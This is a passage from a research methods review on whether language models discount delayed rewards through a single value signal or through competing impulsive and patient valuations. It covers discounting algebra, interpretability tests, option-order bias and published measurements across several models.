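On the competing-systems account, the network makes two valuations of each option, an impulsive one, V_I = D_I(t) × r, and a patient one, V_P = D_P(t) × r, where D_I falls faster with delay. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

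V = wV_I + (1 − w)V_P

*A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices* (Diederich, 2023) describes a well-known version of the competing-systems account by George Loewenstein and colleagues. An affective and a deliberative system each discount exponentially at their own rate, and an option's total value is the deliberative value plus h times the affective value. h is lower when a person has more willpower and higher when other things demand more of their attention. An h of 2/3 produces the same choices as w = 0.4, because choices depend only on the ratio of the two weights.

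The valuations could also stay apart until the output. Each process would then compare the options by itself and push the answer towards its favourite:

log p(later) − log p(sooner) = σ[w(V_I,later − V_I,sooner) + (1 − w)(V_P,later − V_P,sooner)]

Rearranging the terms on the right gives the weighted average again, so competition of this kind produces the same choices as averaging the values first. This is also the easiest kind of competition for a transformer to carry out, since it already adds its components' outputs together.

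Other versions let one process take over completely. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) gives a deliberate system control of the choice with probability α and an automatic system control otherwise. Diederich's own model also describes how the processes unfold over time. Either the impulsive process gathers evidence first and the patient one then takes over, or both run in parallel and influence each other. The model therefore predicts response times, but a transformer's one-word answers can't test those predictions because every answer passes through the same number of layers.

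In a transformer, the nearest substitute for processing time is layer depth. If two systems compete, early layers would favour the sooner reward and later layers would reverse that preference. But a network with a single value signal would show the same pattern if information about the word "now" reached the last token position a few layers before information about the amounts. Researchers also disagree about whether the impulsive process should come first. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* notes that some think people automatically favour immediate rewards, while others have argued the opposite.

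### Why choices alone cannot decide

The table gives the value of $100 at three delays for a single hyperbolic chooser, an impulsive valuation, a patient valuation, and a mixture that is 40% impulsive and 60% patient.

| Valuation | 5 days | 30 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single (k = 0.02) | 90.91 | 62.50 | 21.74 |
| Impulsive (k = 0.2) | 50.00 | 14.29 | 2.70 |
| Patient (k = 0.002) | 99.01 | 94.34 | 73.53 |
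| Mixture (40% impulsive) | 79.41 | 62.32 | 45.20 |

At 30 days, the single chooser and the mixture differ by 18 cents. At 5 and 180 days they are easy to tell apart, so it might seem that a researcher only needs to measure more delays. But that would only rule out one particular hyperbola. For any fixed w,

wD_I(t)r + (1 − w)D_P(t)r = [wD_I(t) + (1 − w)D_P(t)]r = D*(t)r

D* is an ordinary discount function. It equals 1 when there is no delay, because the weights add up to 1, and it falls as the delay grows, because D_I and D_P both fall. A single-value chooser that uses D* gives every reward the same value as the mixture does at every delay.

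The beta-delta model can be written as a weighted average of two valuations. The impulsive valuation, with weight w = 1 − β, counts immediate rewards in full and delayed ones as nothing. The patient valuation, with weight β, discounts by δ^t. In the average, an immediate reward keeps its full value and a delayed reward of size r is worth βδ^t × r. The chooser with β = 0.6 in the earlier examples can therefore also be described as 40% impulsive and 60% patient. Ballard and colleagues' comparison includes a similar model, a weighted sum of two exponentials. McClure and colleagues had linked this model to separate brain systems, but it works as a single discount function. Diederich objects that averaging of this kind makes "the notion of two systems questionable".

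The proof assumes that both valuations depend on the reward amount in the same way. If the impulsive valuation levelled off for large rewards and the patient one did not, the mixture would become more patient as rewards grew. No formula of the form D(t) × r could match that, but a single value that depends on amount and delay in a more complicated way could.

Changing the weights also doesn't show whether there is one system or two. If a prompt about an urgent bill raises the impulsive weight from 0.4 to 0.7, the value of $100 in 30 days falls from $62.32 to $38.30. A single hyperbolic system would produce the same fall if the prompt raised its k from 0.020 to 0.054. At 180 days, though, the mixture's value would fall by $21.25 and the hyperbola's by $12.23. Measurements in several contexts could therefore rule out a single hyperbola with an adjustable k. They could not rule out a single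 system whose whole curve depends on the context c, because D(t, c) = w(c)D_I(t) + (1 − w(c))D_P(t) is one discount function in each context.

Choices are more informative if one system takes over completely. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if a chooser follows their model, its choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover α, the deliberate system's ranking and the automatic system's weights. Suppose the automatic system picks $50 now, $100 in 30 days and $120 in 90 days in the ratio 5:3:2, the deliberate system always picks the $100, and each is in control half the time. When offered only the first two options, this chooser takes the $100 option 2.2 times as often as the $50 option. Adding the third option raises this ratio to 2.6. A single-value chooser that follows the logistic rule, extended to three options, would keep the ratio at 2.2. Masatlioglu and Vu's model also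 fitted an existing set of human choices about delayed rewards better than four standard models, including the logistic one. But the proof covers only choosers that follow the model, and a single-value chooser with a different kind of randomness could also change its ratio.

A good fit is weak evidence about mechanism, so a fitted w of 0.4 is not a reason to look for a component that carries 40% of the weight. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models' choices in a game as a mixture of two ways of planning, with a rule that makes higher-valued actions more likely. It points out that a process can produce this pattern without calculating the values or using the rule. Fitted values are also often unstable in people. When Ballard and colleagues fitted 11 models of delayed-reward choice, estimates for the same person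 from different sets of questions generally had low correlations.

### What differs between the prompt and the answer

The competing-systems account requires the network to compute two separate valuations, V_I and V_P, before combining them, but they need not both be visible in the residual stream. If one attention head writes 0.4 × V_I and another writes 0.6 × V_P along the same direction, the stream contains only their sum, and a probe trained on it finds one value. Researchers would need to examine what each head writes to detect the two valuations.

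Researchers would also need to vary the delay widely. At any fixed delay, the two valuations are exactly proportional (at 30 days the patient one is always 6.6 times the impulsive one), so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. And if a network represents delay in enough detail, a probe may be able to read both valuations even if the network uses neither.

Patching can show how much each part contributes. In the mixture, the value of $100 falls by $17.09 when the delay goes from 5 to 30 days and by $17.12 from 30 to 180 days. The impulsive valuation accounts for 84% of the first fall but only 27% of the second. If a researcher patches in only the impulsive components from the run with the longer delay, the effect should be large for short delays and small for long ones, and the reverse should hold for the patient components. If a single value is instead spread over many components,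 each carrying a fixed share, then patching in any one of them should produce the same fraction of the fall at every delay.

If the valuations are separate, it should also be possible to change each one alone. The intact mixture is indifferent between $50 now and $80.23 in 30 days. Removing the impulsive valuation should lower the delayed amount to $53, while removing the patient one should raise it to $350. In both cases, choices based on the remaining valuation still favour more money over less and follow a recognisable discount curve. Brain studies have not produced this double dissociation.

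By contrast, damage that halves a single value signal also halves V_later − V_sooner, so choices become more random while the indifference point stays at $80.

The third difference is conflict between the valuations. The impulsive and patient valuations rank an immediate $50 and a reward in 30 days differently whenever the delayed amount is between $53 and $350. Many of these choices are still easy. If the delayed reward is $200, the mixture's value is $74.64 higher for waiting, even though the impulsive valuation is $21.43 higher for the immediate $50. A choice between $50 and $170, both in 30 days, is a good comparison because the larger reward has about the same overall advantage, but both valuations are higher for it. A network with one value should treat the two choices as equally easy, while a network with two should have components that push in opposite directions in the first choice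 and in the same direction in the second.

However, finding components that push the choice in opposite directions is only weak evidence for competing systems. In almost any person or model making these choices, the larger amount favours waiting and the longer delay favours taking the sooner reward. The opposing components count as rival valuations only if each one responds to both amount and delay. The options themselves can also compete without separate impulsive and patient systems. *Building a Bridge into the Future* describes a network of this kind, in which units for time and amount feed a pattern of activity for each option, and the first pattern to reach a threshold determines the choice.

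A network might also contain a signal that detects conflict and triggers further processing. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) point out in *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* that detecting a conflict requires two outputs to compare. A signal that was strong for the $200 question and weak for the $170 one would therefore support competing systems. Finding no such signal would not count against them, because two valuations can be added together without anything monitoring whether they disagree.

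The table collects the predictions, using the 40% mixture for the numbers.

| Method | Single value | Competing systems | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Component outputs that affect the choice all follow one discount curve | Some component outputs follow a steep curve and others a shallow one | A probe reads an option's value from the residual stream |
| Patching | Each component's share of the effect is the same at short and long delays | One group matters most at short delays, another at long delays | A few layers restore most of the effect of delay |
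| Steering | Raising an option's value signal works like adding money to that option | Two directions each change one valuation and leave the other unchanged | One direction makes the model more patient or less patient |
| Ablation | Choices become more random, and the indifference point stays near $80 | The indifference point moves to $53 or to $350, depending on which valuation is gone | The model becomes less patient |

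The existing steering result for Qwen3 belongs in the last column. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used a single direction to move the indifference point both ways. Steering could have changed either one system's discount rate or the weight between two systems.

### Choosing without computing a value

Both accounts assume that the network works out what each option is worth. It could instead compare the two amounts, compare the two delays, and decide which difference matters more. Scholten and Read (2010), in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, developed this idea as the tradeoff model. In the simplest form, which Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024) set out in *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, the chooser waits if

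u(r_later) − u(r_sooner) > κ[g(t_later) − g(t_sooner)]

Here u gives the value of an amount, g gives the perceived length of a delay, and κ sets the weight of time relative to money.

In this form, the model is hard to distinguish from the single-value account. Rearranging the terms gives u(r_later) − κg(t_later) > u(r_sooner) − κg(t_sooner), which compares one value per option. A single-value model can also be rewritten as a comparison of amounts and delays. A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.02 prefers $100 in 30 days to $50 now because 62.50 is more than 50. It would make the same choice by comparing the logarithm of the ratio of the amounts, log(100/50) = 0.69, with the logarithm of the discount, log(1 + 30 × 0.02) = 0.47. Since a transformer can add these quantities to the residual stream in any order, researchers would have to look for intermediate results, either a component that carries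 the difference in amounts or one that carries a total for a single option.

Scholten and Read's full model adds functions that weigh the time difference against the money difference, which allows choices that discounting can't explain. In one survey of 196 people, 60% preferred $100 in 19 months to $118 in 22 months. Someone with that preference who discounts at a constant or falling rate should also prefer $100 in 16 months to $118 in 19, because the same three-month wait comes sooner. They should also prefer $118 in 19 months to $136 in 22, because the extra $18 is a smaller proportion of the total. They should therefore prefer $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22, but 62% of people chose the $136. Between the two questions, 28% switched in the direction that discounting rules out and 6% switched the other way. Mixing two valuations doesn't explain these choices either, because a fixed mixture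 of exponential or hyperbolic curves also has a constant or falling rate.

Circular choices are stronger evidence against a single value for each reward. A chooser that gives each reward one value can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, except by mistake. Scholten and Read asked 205 people to compare four rewards in all six possible pairs, once with small amounts and once with large ones. In each set, about three quarters of them made no circular choices, so their choices were compatible with one value per reward. With amounts above $500, 44 people made circular choices in which they waited at each short step but refused to wait over the whole interval, compared with 25 people when the amounts were around $30. Mistakes alone should not depend on the amounts in this way.

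*Money Earlier or Later?* (Ericson, White and colleagues, 2015) compared the accounts by how well they predict new choices. David Laibson and Jonathan Cohen worked on both this paper and the 2004 brain experiment. The paper proposed a model that adds four weighted differences between the options: the absolute and relative differences in money and in time. A relative difference is the absolute difference divided by the average of the two amounts or delays. With weights of 0.1 on the money terms and −0.1 on the time terms, the chance of choosing $20 tomorrow over $10 today is 68%. If both rewards are delayed by another 10 days, the chance rises to 72%, because one day is now a small fraction of the average delay. The model therefore predicts more patience when both rewards are further away, as hyperbolic discounting does, but it has no discount function.

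One thousand people each answered 25 hypothetical questions in one of five wordings. The researchers fitted each model to 75% of the data and tested it on the other 25%, repeating this 100 times with different splits. In all five wordings, three comparison models, including theirs and the tradeoff model, predicted choices better than exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta discounting.

That result is about people, and a language model trained on human text might or might not copy their method along with their choices. Researchers could look for the method in patching results. On the single-value account with k = 0.02, lengthening the delay from 30 to 180 days lowers the value of a $100 reward by $40.76 and that of a $200 reward by $81.52. In the simplest tradeoff model, the effect of the extra delay doesn't depend on the size of the reward. But this test assumes that the network's signal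 is proportional to value. If the signal tracks the logarithm of value, the extra delay lowers it by the same amount for both rewards on the single-value account too.

Attention patterns would be weaker evidence. In studies that track which information people look at, people tend to compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays more often than they combine an option's amount with its delay. But Scholten and colleagues warn that people who compute a value for each option may also compare amounts directly because it is easier. Similarly, an attention head that copies information from the $100 token to the $50 token could fit either account. A chooser may also use both methods. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* discusses the idea that people combine amount and delay when the delay is given as a number of days, but compare the attributes separately when it is given as a calendar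 date. Experimenters could give a transformer the same choices in both formats and check whether the same components affect its choices.

### Adjusted values, many discount rates and surface rules

Another possibility is one value signal that a separate process corrects, as in the self-control model of the dieters' choices. The algebra again fails to separate it from two systems, since

wV_I + (1 − w)V_P = V_I + (1 − w)(V_P − V_I)

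The left side is a mixture, and the right side is an impulsive value plus a correction in favour of waiting. Ablation can separate them if the network's components correspond to these terms. In the mixture, removing either part leaves a network that still chooses in an orderly way. In the corrected version, removing the correction leaves the impulsive chooser, with its indifference point of $350, but removing the impulsive value leaves only (1 − w)(V_P − V_I). This term is zero for any immediate reward and positive for any delayed one, so the damaged network would take $1 in 30 days over $1,000 today, an error that questions with obvious answers would reveal.

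A model may also use many discount rates instead of one or two. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a learning agent from "micro-agents" that each discount exponentially at their own rate and keep their own value estimates, while the agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically. If a transformer works this way, its value signals should range continuously from steep to shallow discounting, and ablating any small group of them should shift the model's patience slightly. If it has two systems, the signals should form two clusters, and the components in each cluster should rise and fall together.

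A spread of slopes could also come from a single discount curve. An MLP can build a smooth curve by adding up many neurons that respond to different ranges of delay, much as short straight lines can approximate a curve. Individual neurons would then appear to discount at different rates, although none of them computes a value on its own. The output of a neuron or group of neurons counts as a valuation only if it affects the choice as that valuation would, at delays and amounts not used to identify that neuron or group.

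Finally, the network may follow a surface rule, such as choosing option A, choosing the larger number, or avoiding any option that contains the word "years". Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that when a prompt gave a deadline that only the sooner investment could meet, a small Qwen3 model still chose the later one about half the time because of the order of the options. The size of the reward had almost no effect. A component that implements a surface rule, such as responding to the word "now", could look like an impulsive system in a patching experiment, and removing it would make the model more patient. But a rule ignores quantities that a valuation must use. If the component's effect is the same for $5 now and $500 now, or disappears when the prompt says "immediately" instead, the component isn't valuing the reward.

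### What "system" can mean when every layer shares one stream

The competing-systems account originally tied each system to particular brain regions. The word "system" is now controversial even for the brain. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi report proposals to replace it with "processing modes" or clusters of characteristics, and they cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which brain activity did not clearly separate intuitive from deliberate thinking. They suggest that both kinds of thinking may use the same circuits.

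Location is even less useful in a transformer, because any later component can use whatever an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Two valuations could be in different heads, in different directions within the same head's output, or in the same neurons under different prompts.

Directions alone also can't show whether a model has one system or several. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the layers involved in temporal preference also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, along a direction at right angles to the one for preference. The same layers can therefore hold unrelated information, so two signals found in the same layers may not belong to one system. Perpendicular directions don't establish that there are two systems, though, because any single-value network needs both the amount and the delay of a reward, and these could also lie along separate directions.

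A definition by function avoids these problems. An impulsive system would be any set of components or directions that takes in amount and delay, computes its own valuation from them, and can still guide an orderly choice when the patient system is disabled. The patient system would have to meet the same conditions. Neither system needs its own layers, and both may use shared components that read the prompt and write the final letter. If disabling those shared components ruins every choice, that result doesn't show how many valuations the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the letter.

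Two valuation systems in a transformer would be independent only to a degree. Layer normalisation rescales the whole residual stream before each block, so removing a large signal that favours later rewards can strengthen the effect of an unchanged signal that favours sooner ones. At a given token position, a valuation in layer 20 can also affect one in layer 25, but not the other way round. Changing only the layer 25 valuation would therefore leave the earlier one unchanged whether or not the two systems are independent. The informative experiment is to change the layer 20 valuation and check whether the one in layer 25 still follows its own discount curve.

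## Checking that the model has a delay preference to explain

These experiments are worth running only on a model whose choices depend on the amount and delay of the rewards. A model that always picks the first option can still answer every question with a valid letter, and its answers can average out to a plausible discount rate. The researcher therefore starts by asking many questions and checking whether the answers change with the amounts and delays.

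### Separating the indifference point from option order

The questions form a grid of delays and later amounts. The sooner reward might be $50 today, and the later reward might range from $50 to $1,500 at delays of 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Some questions should delay both rewards. The numbers should also differ from those in published studies, because a model may repeat the published results. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, changed the wording of classic experiments when adapting them for language models, but they could not rule this out.

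The researcher records the log-probability of each answer letter. Together, the two letters should take up nearly all the probability. If they don't, the difference between their log-probabilities describes an answer the model would rarely give. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) includes this check among six tests of whether a model has a usable preference. Another test offers the same option under both letters, such as $50 today or $50 today. The difference should then be zero, and any remaining difference is a bias towards a letter or a position.

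Even a modest bias toward the first option can distort the estimate of k. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.02 per day is indifferent between $50 now and $80 in 30 days. Suppose that each dollar of value moves the log-probability difference by 0.1, and that being listed first moves it by 1 in an option's favor. With the $50 first, the model switches to waiting only when the later reward reaches $96. With the later reward first, it switches at $64. These switch points imply k values of 0.031 and 0.009. If the researcher records only the more likely letter, the model chooses each option once across the two orders for every amount between $64 and $96, which looks like indifference over a $32 range.

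Averaging the log-probability differences from the two orders cancels the bonus and brings the switch back to $80. Buchanan and Foster, who studied choices between investments, also estimate the bias directly:

u_A − u_B = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

Here u_A and u_B are the logits of the two letters, Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in average squared return (which rises with risk), and α is the bias towards option A. For delay choices, differences in amount and delay would replace Δμ and ΔR. This estimate of α works only if the bias is the same for every question. The bias varied between questions in the largest test of delay choices so far, so asking each question in both orders is safer. The labels need to vary too, because if A always comes first, the researcher cannot tell a bias towards the letter A from a bias towards whichever option is listed first.

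Twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested in this way ranked investments consistently and almost always preferred one with a higher return and lower risk. But changing an option's position could change how strongly a model preferred it. This rarely altered the choice unless the model was close to indifferent, which is where discounting studies take their measurements.

A binary search for the indifference point, which halves the range at each step, is quick but assumes that the averaged difference crosses zero only once. The grid shows whether it does.

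The next check multiplies both amounts by the same number. If value is D(t) × r, a model that is indifferent between $50 now and $80 in 30 days should also be indifferent between $500 now and $800 in 30 days. People usually become more patient as amounts grow, so a model that imitates them would fail this check without being incoherent. Scaling the amounts also tests how log-probabilities depend on value when the model is not indifferent. The chooser with k = 0.02 values $100 in 30 days at $12.50 more than $50 now, and $1,000 in 30 days at $125 more than $500 now. The difference in log-probability between the two options should grow tenfold if it is proportional to the difference in value, and stay the same if it depends only on the ratio of the values. Researchers need to know which of these holds before they interpret the size of a patching effect.

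Finally, the researcher fits the exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta functions and the tradeoff model to some of the data and tests their predictions on delays left out of the fit. The comparison should also include simple rules such as "choose the first option" or "choose the larger number". If the hyperbolic function predicts no better than one of these rules, its fit is not evidence of discounting.

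Researchers should stop the investigation if, after averaging over both orders of the options, a larger later reward does not make the model more willing to wait, or a longer delay does not make it less willing. They should also stop if the model takes $40 in a year over $50 today, or if most questions have no indifference point. If the averages respond correctly but the model's answers usually reverse when the options change places, researchers can study the averaged log-probabilities, but not the letters the model gives.

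### Why published discount rates disagree

The most orderly results come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much in 1 to 60 months. At each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the multiple at which the model was indifferent. The reciprocal of that multiple is the value of the discount function, D, at that delay, so a model indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year has D = 0.5 at 12 months.

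GPT-4o's discount curve was close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit. Greater consistency alone should have improved both fits, so the shape of the curve seems to change with capability.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models. They also compared only two discount functions, and a beta-delta model or a mixture of two valuations might have fitted equally well. They interpret hyperbolic discounting as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but that weight depends on the discount rate k as well as on the curve's shape. For example, a hyperbola with k = 0.5 per month leaves only 3% of a reward's value after five years.

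A year earlier, Ross and colleagues had found steep discounting. They fixed the later reward at $1,000, delayed it by one month to 50 years, and varied the immediate amount from $0 to $1,000. They asked each model every question 100 times. Six of the nine models failed a basic competence test, and four of those preferred $0 now to some positive amount later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than people. These models are now outdated, but the failures show that researchers can easily fit a discount rate to answers that make no sense.

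Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite with a 27-question form that psychologists use to measure discounting. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 per day, while Qwen3-8B, a Claude model, and a Gemini model each had a k of 0.0016. The human comparison group had a k of 0.013, so the models looked five to eight times as patient.

Then they gave the two Qwen models the same questions but used a binary search to find the later amount at which each answer changed. The mean k rose to 0.076 for Qwen3-4B and 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, about six times the human figure. By this method the models were much less patient than people, although the first method had found them much more patient.

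Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Each question on the form shows only whether k is above or below one value. For example, someone who prefers $55 in 7 days to $20 now has a k below 0.25. The score is the k that agrees with the most answers, so a few erratic answers barely affect it. The search produces a k for each question, and a few extreme values can dominate the mean. For Qwen3-4B, the largest k was 0.657 but the median was 0.018, not far from the human figure.

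For Qwen3-8B, the search found a switch in only 8 of the 27 questions, so its mean covers only those 8. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switch as extreme impatience, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's very patient answers on the form. The search only tested later rewards up to 20 times the immediate one, so the largest k it could detect was 2.7 for a delay of 7 days and 0.12 for a delay of 160 days.

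The range of delays can change k even when a chooser is perfectly consistent. The beta-delta chooser with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per day has an apparent k of 0.113 if all the delays are 7 days and 0.042 if they are all 30 days. A single k is comparable across studies only if the chooser is hyperbolic.

The human comparisons differ as well. Ross and colleagues used data from people making choices that involved about $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years, while the 27-question form offers tens of dollars within months. If people have a k of 0.013 for small amounts and 0.002 for large ones, a model with a k of 0.005 for every amount would be more patient than people in a study of small amounts and less patient than people in a study of large ones. The instructions also varied. The Qwen models were told to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job, whereas *Utility Engineering* used a standard prompt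 to ask models which state of the world they would prefer.

Asking for an amount instead of a choice creates a different problem. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models what payment in one year, X, and in ten years, Y, would be as attractive as $100 now. In the beta-delta model, 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, so

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX)

The reported δ is above 1 for four models, which would mean that rewards become more valuable with delay, and the reported β for Gemini 2.0 Flash is 1.13. The δ values appear to be a mistake. The models' median answers were $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten, which give a δ between 0.88 and 0.97. Gemini's β follows from its answers. It asked for no premium for the first year but about $310 for ten years, so the formula gives a β above 1, as if the first year of waiting were a benefit.

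These answers may not be preferences. The median ten-year answer was $259, which is what $100 becomes after ten years at 10% compound interest. The lowest, $150, is what it becomes at 5% simple interest. The models were told that no calculation was needed, but having to give a number may still have led them to apply a familiar formula. If so, finding the components behind these answers would explain how a model calculates interest rather than how it chooses between rewards.

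The effect of delay can even have the wrong sign. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the delay d and the premium r, the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one, and fitted

p(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b_d d + b_p r)))

A normal discounter has a negative b_d and a positive b_p, so it needs a larger premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B showed this pattern, although it discounted little over short delays. Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, needing a smaller premium for a longer wait. A formula with one coefficient for delay cannot show whether this reversal holds across the whole grid. Both models also reasoned in writing before they answered, so the results may not apply to one-word choices. Tak and colleagues limited this analysis to reasoning models because models that answered directly often failed basic tests of consistency.

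### The 30-model deadline test

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested consistency most thoroughly. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. Most prompts also gave a deadline, from 1 month to 50 years, by which the investment had to pay off. Each model received 960 prompts, which combined the three larger rewards with ten deadline conditions (including no deadline), two orders, two sets of labels and eight descriptions of the situation. All 28,800 answers were valid choices.

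With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so there is a correct answer. The researchers call the share of correct answers at these deadlines "coherence". The table gives results for four models. The first number in each cell is how often the model chose the ten-year reward, and the second is how often it gave the same answer in both orders.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
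|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% / 92% | 99% / 98% | 94% / 92% | 88% / 92% |
| 6 months | 0% / 100% | 14% / 73% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 year | 47% / 6% | 55% / 23% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 2 years | 50% / 0% | 82% / 65% | 0% / 100% | 1% / 98% |
| 5 years | 53% / 6% | 92% / 83% | 0% / 100% | 3% / 94% |
| 10 years | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 years | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 98% | 82% / 73% |

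The same researchers went on to study the internals of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small Qwen3 model mentioned earlier. Its roughly even split at deadlines of one to five years comes from nearly always picking the option listed first. Out of 48 pairs of questions at each deadline, it chose the same option in both orders about three times at one year, never at two years and about three times at five. The size of the reward and the choice of labels (a and b or x and y) made almost no difference. The description of the situation had some effect, but less than the order.

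The order bias disappeared at deadlines of 6 months and 10 years, which match the payment dates in the options, so a single constant α would misdescribe this model. The older Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size but trained differently, changed more gradually with the deadline. It was also wrong more often, choosing the ten-year reward 82% of the time when the deadline was two years away.

Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 looks much more like it has a preference. It chose the later reward 92% of the time when the sooner one was listed first and 100% of the time when the later one was. For a hyperbolic chooser, preferring $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months implies a k below 0.0015 per day. But a model that always takes the larger number would make the same choices. The size of the reward had little effect here either (94%, 100% and 94% for the three amounts), which could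 mean that even $100,000 was far above the model's indifference point. Researchers would have to lower the later reward towards $20,000 to find out. If the model still chose $21,000 in ten years, it would be comparing numbers and ignoring the delay.

With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was listed second. Haiku chose the later reward 100% of the time when it was listed second and 23% when it was listed first, and Sonnet chose it 94% and 17% of the time. Averaging over the two orders hides this bias, because the averages of 62% for Haiku and 55% for Sonnet look like a mild preference for waiting.

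The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year reward when the deadline was under 10 years, and almost always chose it when the deadline was exactly 10. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models follow a fixed rule, "under 10 years means short-term", and do not work out which reward can arrive in time. The smaller Claude models give this some support, because their answers began to depend on option order at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.7, which stayed consistent at those deadlines. The later reward always arrived at 10 years, so a model that correctly checked each payment date would also switch at 10. If the later payment were moved to 7 or 15 years, a model that checked the dates would switch at the new one, while a model following the fixed rule would still switch at 10.

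Even perfect coherence would not show that a model discounts, because a model can reject a reward that arrives after the deadline without working out what either reward is worth. The prompts without a deadline are better evidence about value. On those prompts, GPT-5.4 responded most clearly to the dollar amount of the four models in the table. It chose the later reward 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and always at $300,000 and $500,000. For Opus 4.7, the share rose from 81% to 100%.

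### When option order decides the choice

If a model picks the first option whatever the rewards are, its choice doesn't depend on a value computation, so neither the single-value nor the competing-systems account applies. Activation patching would still produce results, because some components must carry the information about which option came first. A researcher who presented the options in only one order could mistake these components for an impulsive or a patient system, as with the surface rules described earlier.

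The model may still calculate values that are too weak to change its answer. In the earlier example, the bias was worth $10, so the rewards decided the choice only when their values differed by more than that. If the bias were worth $1,000, the rewards would almost never decide the choice, but the average over both orders would still recover the preference. Patching and steering experiments on such a model should target this average, with every prompt run in both orders.

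Choosing a model is also a problem. Only commercial models reached 95% coherence or more in the deadline test: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Outside researchers cannot read or change these models' activations. Most of the open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, which take the least compute to study, scored below 50%.

The developers of all these models have since replaced them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were among the newest in the deadline test, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The results may not hold for newer models, because different training was enough to produce different patterns in two Qwen models of the same size. Researchers therefore need to repeat the behavioural tests on the exact version whose internals they plan to study, using the same prompts for both.

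## Reading value from activations

Once a model's choices respond sensibly to amount and delay, researchers can look for the quantities behind those choices in its activations. Probes are the starting point that takes the least compute, because the model processes each prompt only once and researchers can train any number of probes on the saved activations. But probe results are easy to misinterpret, because a probe can accurately predict the value of a delayed reward even if the model never computes that value.

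### Which token, which layer and which quantity

In the transformers behind chatbots, the activations at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "$100 in 30 days", the delay comes after "100", so the residual stream at "100" may contain the amount but not the discounted value, which can first appear at "days". If this option is listed first, the activations at "days" can't reflect a comparison with the second option. That comparison becomes possible only when the model reads the second option, and its result has to reach the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. Researchers therefore need separate probes at the end of each option and at the last token.

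Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed similar positions for plain numbers. They asked seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger, one in ordinary notation and one in scientific notation. Linear probes read the size of each number at its last token. At the last token of the prompt, a classifier identified the larger number at least 93% of the time in every model, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. A comparison can therefore be readable at the token where the model answers and still have little influence on the answer.

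To choose a layer, researchers train a probe at every layer and compare the probes on held-out data. The comparison is useless if the prompts contain too few distinct quantities. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained probes on 26 numbers using 4,096-dimensional activations. The probes fitted perfectly at every layer, so their fit couldn't be used to choose between layers. A grid of five amounts and five delays has only 25 distinct offers and would have the same problem. Researchers should use many more offers, penalise large probe weights, and test on amounts and delays absent from training.

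| Quantity to predict | Label for each prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Dollars, or their logarithm | Every amount appears with every delay |
| Delay | Days, or their logarithm | Every delay appears with every amount, in several wordings |
| Immediacy | Now or later | Immediate and delayed offers have the same subjective values |
| Subjective value | The immediate amount that the model treats as equally good | Offers of equal value differ in amount and delay |
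| Final choice | log p(later) − log p(sooner) | The same offer wins some choices and loses others |

Ordinary delayed-reward questions don't control for amount and delay separately. The later reward is always larger, so a probe for delay can succeed by reading the amount. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* dealt with a related problem in its money questions by multiplying both amounts by the same factor, which changed the dollar values but not their ratio.

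Another useful control is a probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector and makes no choices. If this probe predicts the labels equally well, the wording of the offers is enough to explain the result.

### How separate codes can pass for value

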